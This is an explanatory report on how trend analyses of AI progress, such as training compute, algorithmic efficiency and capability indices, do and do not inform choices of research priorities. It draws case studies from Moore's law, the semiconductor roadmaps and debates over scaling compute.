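# Trend analyses of AI progress and the choice of research priorities

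## What a trend shows and what a choice of research needs

A trend analysis of AI progress fits a curve to past measurements of AI systems, or of the resources behind them, usually against time. Many such studies then extend the curve to estimate values a year or a decade ahead. People who build more capable AI, try to make AI safe, or fund either kind of work look to these studies when deciding which lines of research to put more effort into. A trend can help with that choice, but it leaves out most of what the choice depends on.

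### What the studies plot

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, reports in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

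Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's result with a third of the compute, that is a threefold gain. The term is a little misleading because it also covers gains from better training data. Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than compute. Anson Ho gathered the published estimates for Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found values from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

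A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks. Good models soon get nearly everything right, and the benchmark can then no longer measure further improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability.

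Exponential growth is easy to fit because it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If compute starts at C₀ and grows fivefold a year, then after t years it reaches C = C₀ × 5^t, so log C = log C₀ + t log 5. The analyst looks for the slope and starting height that leave the smallest gaps between the line and the data. The slope gives the doubling time, which here is ln 2 / ln 5 years, or about 5.2 months. To extrapolate, the analyst puts a later date into the formula. Five more years at the same pace would multiply compute by 3,125. Epoch AI's interval runs from fourfold to sixfold growth a year, which gives a range of 1,024 to 7,776. This range assumes that the growth continues.

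Analysts also choose the shape of the curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Each was fitted to early data and tested on later data, mainly from the next six months. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the growth rate remained uncertain. The fourth measure, based on coding tasks under tight limits, showed no acceleration.

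### When extending the line works

The best general evidence on forecasting from trends comes from outside AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) took cost records for 53 technologies and, using only the data available at past dates, forecast later costs by extending the average rate of change. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is the previous year's plus a steady change and a random shock. The shocks add up, so the error bars widen the further ahead one looks. Trends sometimes broke, but not sharply or often enough to spoil the forecasts. For solar panels, with data up to 2013, the method gave a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above the 2013 price, which is an estimate a planner can use. Farmer and Lafond warn that a single number without such a probability can be dangerous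 when the uncertainty is large.

A trend lasts as long as its causes do. Sales of AI chips, measured in computing power per quarter, grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. According to Epoch AI, they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending the 2023 growth rate for two more years would have overestimated sales by a factor of nearly six.

The opposite mistake, calling a plateau too early, has been more common in AI lately. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons, which METR had found to double every seven months. The fit put the point where growth stops speeding up at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts this paper first in a list of such mistakes, because the next model to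 come out did not follow the curve. Next on the list are forecasts of solar deployment and of birth rates, which repeatedly predicted a levelling-off that did not happen. Ge and colleagues said they were not offering a forecast of their own, only showing that the data could not rule out a plateau, which was correct at the time.

Their model also offers a useful explanation for the long run of growth. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for training in reasoning. The product of a series of such curves keeps growing roughly exponentially, though at a falling rate, until the last curve flattens. If AI has advanced this way, the trend has continued because researchers kept finding the next thing to work on, and that is the choice people hope to base on the trend.

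For someone who doesn't understand a trend's causes, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. Under the corresponding distribution, a trend that has lasted T years survives another s years with probability T/(T + s). Counting from 2019 gives T = 7 and a 22% chance of a change within the next two years. But the rule counts from the last change of shape, and the ECI's slope rose from 6 points a year to 14 in September 2024. Counting from then gives a chance of about one half that the trend will change again within two years. The rule also doesn't predict whether the slope will rise or fall.

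People also fail to predict when progress will speed up. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed figures from early 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would bring and found that several were too slow. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last or fall back, and Todd had often assumed a pace between the two. A formal forecast from August 2025 put AI at 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. A forecast that a trend will continue is incomplete unless it specifies which past period defines the trend.

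### What the height of the line means

Even if a trend line continues, a decision-maker still has to know what a point on it means in practice. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, grants that straight lines often hold for another year or two. It objects that the quantity on the vertical axis doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly, but nobody could tell which perplexity goes with which standard of chess without building the model and testing it.

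Test scores have the same problem in a milder form. They put models in a fairly reliable order, but the size of a gap means little. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* discusses what test results can and cannot measure. The ECI's equal steps come from an assumed curve that links ability to score. Epoch AI notes that when the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be nearly three doublings. The same progress looks steady on a chart of the ECI and explosive on a chart of time horizons, and neither chart shows what a laboratory can now do that it couldn't do before.

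*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation suits tasks AI can already do at some minimal level but fails for tasks it cannot do at all, because there is no trend yet to extend. Erdil's evidence is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. This is the most awkward gap for choosing research projects, because much research aims at things nobody can do yet, and that is where a forecast would be most useful.

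### What a priority decision needs

A decision about priorities needs a decision-maker, a set of options, an objective, and an estimate of each option's marginal value, meaning how much one more unit of effort on it would add towards the objective. Trend studies mostly supply none of these. They often report how much each factor has contributed so far, which resembles marginal value but can rank the options in the opposite order.

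Suppose two lines of research, X and Y, have together raised a score by 100 points, 80 of them from X, and the gains from each line grow with the square root of the number of people on it. X has 100 people, and 8 × √100 = 80. Y has 4 people, and 10 × √4 = 20. One more person on X would add 8 × (√101 − √100), or about 0.4 points. One more person on Y would add 10 × (√5 − √4), or about 2.4 points, which is about six times as much, even though X produced 80% of past progress. But X could have produced the same 80% and still be the better place for the next person, if each person on X added a steady 0.8 points and more people on Y would add nothing.

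Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concludes that better algorithms mattered less than the scaling of compute over the previous decade. This finding is about total contributions, so it doesn't show whether buying chips would now help more than hiring researchers. According to Epoch AI's summary, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces most of the efficiency gain it measured to two changes: a switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Those gains have already been made, and they are little guide to how much the next idea would help.

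Even a trend that forecasts well can leave the cause unclear. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall with time, while under Wright's law they fall with cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two on past data and finds that their errors mostly have the same sign and a similar size. A forecaster can therefore use either, but a government deciding whether to subsidise production needs to know which law holds, because buying more brings the price down sooner only under Wright's law.

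### What a forecast is worth

Decision analysts measure the worth of a forecast by its value of information, which is the benefit of learning how an uncertain matter turns out before making a choice instead of after. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the idea to work by Schlaifer, Raiffa and Howard between 1959 and 1967. For someone who is neutral about risk, this value is the expected gain from learning the outcome first.

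Suppose a laboratory can fund one of two projects. Project A yields a benefit of 10 if training compute keeps growing, which has probability 0.6, and nothing if growth stalls. Project B yields 4 either way. Without further information, the laboratory picks A, because its expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6. With a perfect forecast before the decision, the laboratory would pick A if growth will continue and B if it will stall. Its expected benefit would then be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, so the forecast is worth 7.6 − 6 = 1.6.

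If A yielded 5 in the bad case instead of nothing, A would beat B whatever happened to compute. Even a perfectly accurate forecast on a subject of great interest would then have no value to this laboratory, because no answer would change what the laboratory does.

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, and errors reduce their value more than one might guess. With the original payoffs, if the forecast is right 80% of the time, whichever way things turn out, its value falls from 1.6 to 0.56. Below about 69% accuracy it is worth nothing, because A would remain the better choice even after an unfavorable forecast. The value of a perfect forecast is therefore an upper limit. Richard de Neufville, who teaches the method at MIT, calls the hypothetical perfect test a "Cassandra machine" and uses it to rule out any real test that costs more than this limit.

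The same forecast has a different value for different people. A capability researcher wants AI systems to perform better and chooses among methods, so a compute forecast matters if one method overtakes another only at larger scale. A safety researcher wants to make harm less likely or less severe, and cares what AI systems will be able to do by the time the work is ready. If the same safeguard is the best one to build whether or not compute keeps growing, the forecast that was worth 1.6 to the laboratory is worth nothing to the safety researcher. Their objectives can also conflict, since a result that speeds up AI may advance the first researcher's goal and set back the second's.

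Funders choose among people and fields, must guess what others will fund, and can hold money back until they know more. Some do their own forecasting. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has published a report on when human-level machine intelligence might arrive. Its author drew on years of following the field and did not do a new literature search. Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), expects that AI systems that forecast well could soon inform AI safety grants, though forecasters of every kind have so far done badly at forecasting AI itself.

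In each of the eight cases below, people drew or could have drawn advice about research from a trend, a measurement or a forecast. This report examines whether the data alone supported the advice or whether the advice also depended on another premise, usually about marginal value or about what a point on the curve means in practice. Where enough time has passed, it also examines whether the advice turned out to be good.

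## Moore's law and the semiconductor roadmap

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at first every year and later every two years. From 1992 to 2015, the chip industry used this trend to plan its research. Companies, suppliers and public funders worked from tables of dated technical requirements based on the expected curve. All this research aimed to make chips denser and cheaper, so its nearest counterpart in AI is work on capabilities.

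### The observation and its revision

Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He observed that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years and to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

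Moore made his forecast to convince readers that chips would make electronics cheap, not to plan research. He told Gibbs (1997), in *Gordon E. Moore*, that the forecast's precision didn't matter for that argument.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, traced the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 to three causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area, which together make a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design, which wasted less of the chip's surface. He saw no reason for the first two causes to weaken soon, but little wasted surface was left, and he thought design could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that by the end of the decade doubling would take about two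 years instead of one. This roughly matches the growth from the first two causes alone, since a 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling every 21 months.

By 1975, the factor that had contributed most to past growth had the least room to contribute more. Anyone deciding where to assign engineers then needed to know this, and Moore's single trend line from 1965 could not have shown it.

### From the curve to a table of requirements

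In the 1980s American chip makers were losing ground to Japan, and they pooled some of their research in two consortia. The Semiconductor Research Corporation funded university work, and SEMATECH worked on manufacturing. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) dates the first semiconductor roadmaps to SEMATECH in 1987. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the companies' trade body, produced a roadmap for the whole US industry in 1992 and revised it in 1994 and 1997. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

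*The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 1997) started with the target of cutting the cost of each function on a chip by 25–30% a year for another 15 years, the same rate the industry had always achieved. It then extended past trends in memory capacity and processor performance, and gave each generation of chips a year and a feature size, which is roughly the width of the smallest details.

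Under the roadmap, for example, memory chips were to grow from 17.2 billion bits in 2006 to 68.7 billion in 2009, a fourfold increase. Shrinking the features from 100 to 70 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) would fit (100/70)², or about 2.04, times as many memory cells into the same area. The planners also let the chip grow from 790 to 1,120 square millimetres, a factor of 1.42. Together these changes give a factor of 2.9, so designers had to gain the remaining factor of about 1.4 by making the cell more compact.

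Eleven working groups then derived detailed requirements from these targets. Their members came from chip makers, equipment suppliers, universities and government laboratories. Seven groups each took a stage of design or production, and four took matters common to all stages, such as measurement and defects. The lithography group dealt with printing circuit patterns onto silicon. Its table of requirements included these rows, all in nanometres:

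| Year of first shipment | 1997 | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size (memory) | 250 | 180 | 150 | 130 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Gate length (processors) | 200 | 140 | 120 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 35 |
| Permitted variation in gate length | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted misalignment between layers | 85 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 20 |

The gate is the part of a transistor that switches it on and off. The permitted variation is a tenth of the gate length, rounded, so it can be calculated directly from the target. Other groups derived requirements similarly. With existing materials, a chip would eventually need 14 layers of wiring instead of 6, so the industry needed copper wires and better insulators between them. The insulating layer under the gate would shrink to about 2 nm. At that thickness, current leaks through the usual material,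 so the industry needed a new one.

Next, the groups compared each requirement with what engineers knew how to do. They coloured each cell of the table to show whether a solution existed, researchers were pursuing one, or nobody knew of one. Cells with no known solution were red, and engineers came to call a column of them the "red brick wall". Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, also defines a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research and development. For misalignment, the lithography group expected improvements to level off at around 30 nm. The table required 25 nm in 2009, so the group had found a gap 12 years ahead.

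The red cells gave planners some information about the marginal value of work on each requirement, which the curve alone could not. A generation of chips can ship only when manufacturers can meet every requirement. Suppose that, at current effort, the lithography for a generation will be ready in 2011, the gate insulator in 2009 and the wiring in 2008. Each year saved on lithography, up to two, would bring the generation forward by a year, but finishing the wiring early would make no difference to the date. A red cell didn't show how much a solution would cost or which approach was most likely to work.

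Nobody had the authority to assign the work the roadmaps called for. In *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study of the published editions, Kyu stresses that they contained no execution plans and made no one responsible for the milestones. Individual companies mostly paid for work on the next generation or two of technology, while consortia, universities and federal programmes took on more of the work on later generations. The Semiconductor Research Corporation and SEMATECH aligned their programmes with the roadmap, and some government agencies used it to guide their spending. In 1997 the industry and the Department of Defense also started a programme of university research centres to work on some of the hardest problems.

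### How one forecast turned out

Kyu follows one requirement, the area of a memory cell, through eight editions of the roadmap. In 2001 the planners called for 0.135 square micrometres that year, 0.060 in 2003 and 0.0041 in 2013. They had production-ready solutions for the next year, known but unproven ones from 2003, and none for 2013. Researchers knew that shrinking alone would not be enough, so they started early on alternatives. By 2007 they had a solution, a radical change in the structure of the transistor, and it was ready by 2013. The 2013 edition listed a cell area of 0.0047 square micrometres for that year, within 15% of the target set 12 years earlier.

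The short-term forecast was worse. By 2003 the planners had raised their figure for that year from 0.060 to 0.082. But the long-term forecast mattered more for research because of lead time, the time from starting a project to having a usable result. Kyu puts the lead time for breakthroughs of this kind at 12 to 15 years, so even a perfect five-year forecast would have come too late to help.

### A forecast that people act on

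A forecast is reflexive if people's reactions to it change the outcome. Suppose a toolmaker can spend $4 million to develop a printing machine. The machine will earn $10 million if another company has the right light-sensitive coating ready in the same year, and nothing if it doesn't. The toolmaker should invest only if it thinks the coating has more than a 40% chance of being ready. The coating company faces the same choice. If each thinks the other has a 30% chance of being ready, neither invests, and their doubts prove correct. If a roadmap with an agreed date raises both estimates to 80%, both invest, and the new generation of chips can arrive on that date.

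Moore told Gibbs that his law had in one respect "become a self-fulfilling prophecy," because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and put in the effort to do so. He also thought the curve had helped Japanese memory makers, because they could now see where the industry was going.

Competition could also make the dates wrong. The Semiconductor Industry Association observed that leading companies tried to beat the roadmap's dates. Chips with 250 nm features shipped in 1997, a year earlier than forecast in 1994, and the planners moved the 180 nm generation forward from 2001 to 1999. They expected many of the new figures to be obsolete within two or three years and counted this as a measure of success. That view is reasonable for a planner, but it makes the roadmap hard to judge as a forecast.

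Reflexivity can't explain the whole trend, which had run for more than 25 years before the first industry roadmap. Moore told Fortune (2002) that his law did not drive Intel, the company he co-founded, in its early years. Deliberate pushing came only with the last few generations of technology. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (Bits&Chips, 2023) reports that Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, instead attributes the steady pace to a learning curve like those in other industries, in line with Wright's law.

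The timing offers some evidence that the roadmaps sped up progress. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, describes a marked acceleration in chip technology from the mid-1990s, the same decade in which a new US research strategy emerged. But demand was also booming, and the Semiconductor Industry Association credited market growth for the faster pace. Kyu concludes that cause and effect remain hard to demonstrate. The roadmaps probably did more to get people working on particular obstacles early, and in coordination with their suppliers, than to create the trend.

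### What the plan depended on and what it cost

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed that if engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by k, then k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches k times faster, and the heat per unit area stays the same. Kyu argues that this physical theory let the roadmap's planners project their requirements and predict where existing methods would fail.

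Rival chip makers also had reasons to cooperate. They depended on many of the same equipment suppliers, and lithography alone accounted for more than 35% of the cost of making a chip. Sales of a new tool could not always pay for its development. The companies also shared the goal of lowering costs, because falling costs had helped the chip market grow by about 15% a year for 35 years.

The roadmap narrowed the search by concentrating on CMOS, the standard way of making silicon transistors, which accounted for over 75% of world chip consumption. In the early 1990s engineers still commonly used other processes for high-speed and radio circuits. CMOS later overtook those processes, and Kyu calls the decision to back it lucky. Nobody knows how far the alternatives would have come with the same money and attention. Even within CMOS, most of the funding went to the next two generations, and the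 1997 planners worried that later ones got too little.

The planners also assumed that the industry's past pace was worth maintaining, which the trend alone could not show. They cited economic and competitive necessity but did not weigh the benefit of each new generation against its cost. The cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015, and many companies could no longer afford to keep up. Moore had put the whole industry's research spending at $20–30 billion a year in 1997. By 2016 it was $56.5 billion, or 15.5% of revenue, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2017). Meanwhile, chip sales grew by only 4.8% a year between 1996 and 2016.

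The industry gradually came to rely less on the single curve. In 2005 the ITRS planners added a second direction, "More than Moore", for functions such as radio and sensing that don't necessarily improve as components shrink. The ITRS ended in 2015, and the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems replaced it. In that roadmap's 2017 edition, the first red cell for memory-cell area was only four years away, compared with 12 in 2001. The United States has two newer plans. According to the trade publication I-Connect007, the Decadal Plan identifies what the industry needs and the MAPT Roadmap covers how to achieve it, within limits on energy, the environment and the workforce.

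### What carries over to AI

Some of these conditions hold for AI. AI companies share hardware suppliers, and a target for training compute breaks down into chips, electricity and money. The companies also compete to keep up with a trend, as chip makers did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists reflexivity among the problems with forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

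A target for AI capability is much harder to break down into technical requirements. A lithographer in 1997 could work out that a 50 nm gate needed a tolerance of 5 nm, but nobody can work out from a benchmark score how good each part of a training method has to be. Unlike nanometres, benchmarks also become less useful as measures over time, and Sarma and colleagues point out that leading ones often saturate within two years. They also find that forecasters define AGI differently, so there is no agreed target, and that laboratories may not want to share measurements of how far AI is speeding up their own research.

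Safety researchers could still borrow the practice of marking gaps. They could estimate when AI will gain a dangerous ability, list the safeguards needed by then and mark the ones nobody knows how to build. But in the chip industry, a missing solution delayed the next generation because companies couldn't make the chips without it. An AI company can release a model even if the safeguard doesn't exist, so marking a gap would delay nothing unless companies or governments agreed to wait for the solution.

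## The growth of training compute and the opposite advice drawn from it

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than chips have improved. OpenAI measured this growth in 2018, and people soon used it to support contradictory advice. Some told researchers to choose methods that could use ever more compute, while others told them to prepare for when nobody could afford any more. Nearly all of this advice was about capabilities research.

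### The trend

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018 as "AI and Compute", compares AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute to train. Since 2012 the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law.

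OpenAI picked results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Where possible, it counted the operations used to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of their top speed. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.) OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold increase.

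Because of how OpenAI chose the data, the trend describes the largest training runs, not the most important research. OpenAI also listed recent results that had needed little compute. One was the paper that introduced the transformer, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop, but said that past trends couldn't show how long it would last. It recommended starting work on safety and malicious use right away, and asked governments to consider more funding for academic AI research, some of which was becoming expensive. Unlike most of the advice others drew from the trend, the safety advice needed only a reasonable chance of rapid growth to make sense.

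Other readers disagreed about what the trend meant for the value of more compute. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast". According to *On AI and Compute*, Carey thought that experiments would pass some compute milestones that might be promising for research. Ben Garfinkel was more pessimistic. He reasoned that people already knew how much AI had improved, so learning that this had taken a huge increase in compute meant that each unit of compute had produced less improvement than they thought. That was a reason to expect less from adding more. Both agreed that the pace couldn't last.

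Growth has since slowed to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's data from 2020 on. Part of the difference may be due to the two studies choosing their models differently. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. That is 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, or about 1,600 times as much compute as OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020.

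### Sutton's case for methods that can use more compute

In *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019) argued that researchers usually plan as if their compute will stay the same. Under that assumption, one of the few ways to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available, and general methods that can use it outperform systems that rely on built-in knowledge.

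Sutton's first example is chess, where most researchers had worked on methods based on human understanding of the game, but massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced detectors that researchers had designed by hand. Sutton advised researchers to work on search and learning, the two kinds of method that seemed able to keep improving however much compute was added.

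These examples are all successes. Sutton didn't count the general, compute-intensive methods that failed, so the essay can't show how often such methods succeed. Success can also take a long time. A researcher who chose search and learning for Go in 1997 was right, but would have waited another two decades for proof.

The argument also depends on who has the compute. Sutton expected compute to grow because its price keeps falling, which helps everyone. But most of the recent growth has come from spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute. At these rates, a researcher with a fixed budget would have about 7 times as much compute after five years, while the largest runs would have grown about 3,000-fold. A method that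 overtakes its rivals only at 1,000 times today's compute could therefore be a good bet for a large company but a poor one for a university group.

Extra compute also doesn't become useful by itself. OpenAI attributed the growth up to 2018 mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Between 2014 and 2016, larger runs had limited value because each added chip helped less than the one before. Drawing on experience of training models, Beren (2026) likewise warns in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that scaling is harder than people now tend to assume.

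### Thompson's estimate of what lower error rates would cost

A year after Sutton's essay, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues came close to giving the opposite advice in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text. For each task, they fitted a curve relating the error rate to the compute used.

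Theory gives a reason to expect the compute used in training to rise steeply as performance improves. In general, error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. Neural networks work well when they have more parameters (adjustable numbers) than examples, so the network must also be at least four times as large. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it rises at least 16-fold. Compute therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

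The published results were much worse than this limit. On ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, compute grew with about the 14th power. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% is an improvement by a factor of 2.3, and 2.3¹⁴ is about 116,000. Using the prices of existing hardware, Thompson and colleagues projected these costs:

| ImageNet error rate | Operations, power law | Cost | Operations, exponential curve | Cost |
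|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (2020) | 10²³ | $1 million | 10²³ | $1 million |
| 5% | 10²⁸ | $100 billion | 10³⁶ | $10¹⁹ |
| 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | 10¹²⁹ | $10¹¹² |

The two curves fitted the data about equally well, but the costs they give for reaching a 5% error rate differ by a factor of 100 million. Both costs are unaffordable, so this uncertainty barely weakens the claim that progress couldn't continue in the same way. But it makes it much harder to estimate how much more efficient the methods would have to become.

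Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They concluded that researchers would have to make deep learning far more efficient or move to other kinds of machine learning. The alternatives they discussed included models with built-in expert knowledge, an approach Sutton had advised against. They granted that such models stop improving if the experts have missed something relevant.

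The argument lacks the premise that the alternatives would work. Scaling can be unaffordable without anything else being better. The compression methods in their survey had reduced compute by factors of 2 and 8, while the more optimistic curve required a factor of 100,000. They also estimated that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, so a 100,000-fold gain would take 15 years at that pace. They found hope in the gap between practice and theory, since with a fourth power the same cut in error would need only 28 times as much compute, but knowing the theoretical limit doesn't provide a method for reaching it.

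The targets also became less important. After image classifiers began to beat people on some tasks, researchers built the largest models for games and then for language. The cost of reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet is a poor guide to the cost of a useful language model.

### Lohn and Musser's projection of training costs

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, estimated the cost of keeping up with OpenAI's trend. At the advertised price and top speed of Google's AI chips, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, which would have cost roughly $1.65 million. To stay on the trend at the end of 2021, a model would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million.

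US gross domestic product (GDP) would be about 60,000 times that sum, or 16 doublings away. Sixteen doublings at 3.4 months each take four and a half years, so one training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Cheaper chips would delay this only slightly. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027.

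The supply of chips led to a similar conclusion. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year and that each lasted three years. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would need all of those chips for their entire working lives. If the supply were ten times larger than estimated, this would happen only a year later. They also said that so many chips would be hard to coordinate, because congestion arises when chips pass results to one another.

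Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, and thought growth would probably slow rather than stop abruptly. They saw signs that it had already begun to slow, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute predicted by the trend line. They reasoned that if progress was going to depend more on algorithms, governments should put more effort into talent. They recommended more spending on AI education, more visas for AI researchers, and technical training alongside any compute the government provided. They also wanted outside researchers to have access to large models they couldn't train themselves.

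Lohn and Musser acknowledged that algorithms would have to improve much faster than before to make up for slower growth in compute, and they doubted that this would fully happen. By their own figures, better methods cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25 between 2012 and 2018, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. They argued that improving algorithms takes more human expertise than buying chips does, which is plausible. But they did not estimate how much progress another researcher would bring, or compare that with spending the same money on compute.

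The advice also depends on what a government wants. New ideas spread quickly. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. A government that wants AI to advance can welcome this spread, but if it wants to stay ahead of a rival, chips may give it a longer lead than ideas do.

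### Hooker's case against relying on scale

The most prominent recent version of the argument for efficiency is *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) by Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere. It argues that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that Hooker found the same pattern across two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models.

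Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute with improving AI. These include training on examples of instructions, reasoning step by step, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. She expects future gains from using more compute when a model answers, from custom-made data, and from better interfaces between people and AI. She argues that the belief in scaling has marginalized universities in AI research.

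The comparisons of model size are weaker evidence than they seem. A model with few parameters can still take a great deal of compute to train if its developers use more text. Distillation requires someone to have trained a larger model first. Models that compute more when answering still rely on compute, so their success would weaken the case for ever larger training runs but fit Sutton's advice rather well.

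Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested Hooker's claim on about 7,000 models, including those on the same leaderboard and newer ones. To estimate how well the best models do with a given amount of training compute, they fitted a curve for each of six tests that 98% of models fall below. On four tests, the curve from one period also held for the models of the next, so newer methods had done little to raise the best scores for a given amount of compute. In mathematics, those scores kept improving.

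They then looked at model size and found that the best recent models with 13 billion parameters can reach about 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. By their fitted formula, doubling the size of such a model would add about three times as many points on MMLU-Pro as on the mathematics test, where little room for improvement is left. Hooker's claim therefore holds much better for mathematics than for knowledge. Unlike most trend studies, this one gives some evidence about marginal value, though only for these tests and for models that anyone can download.

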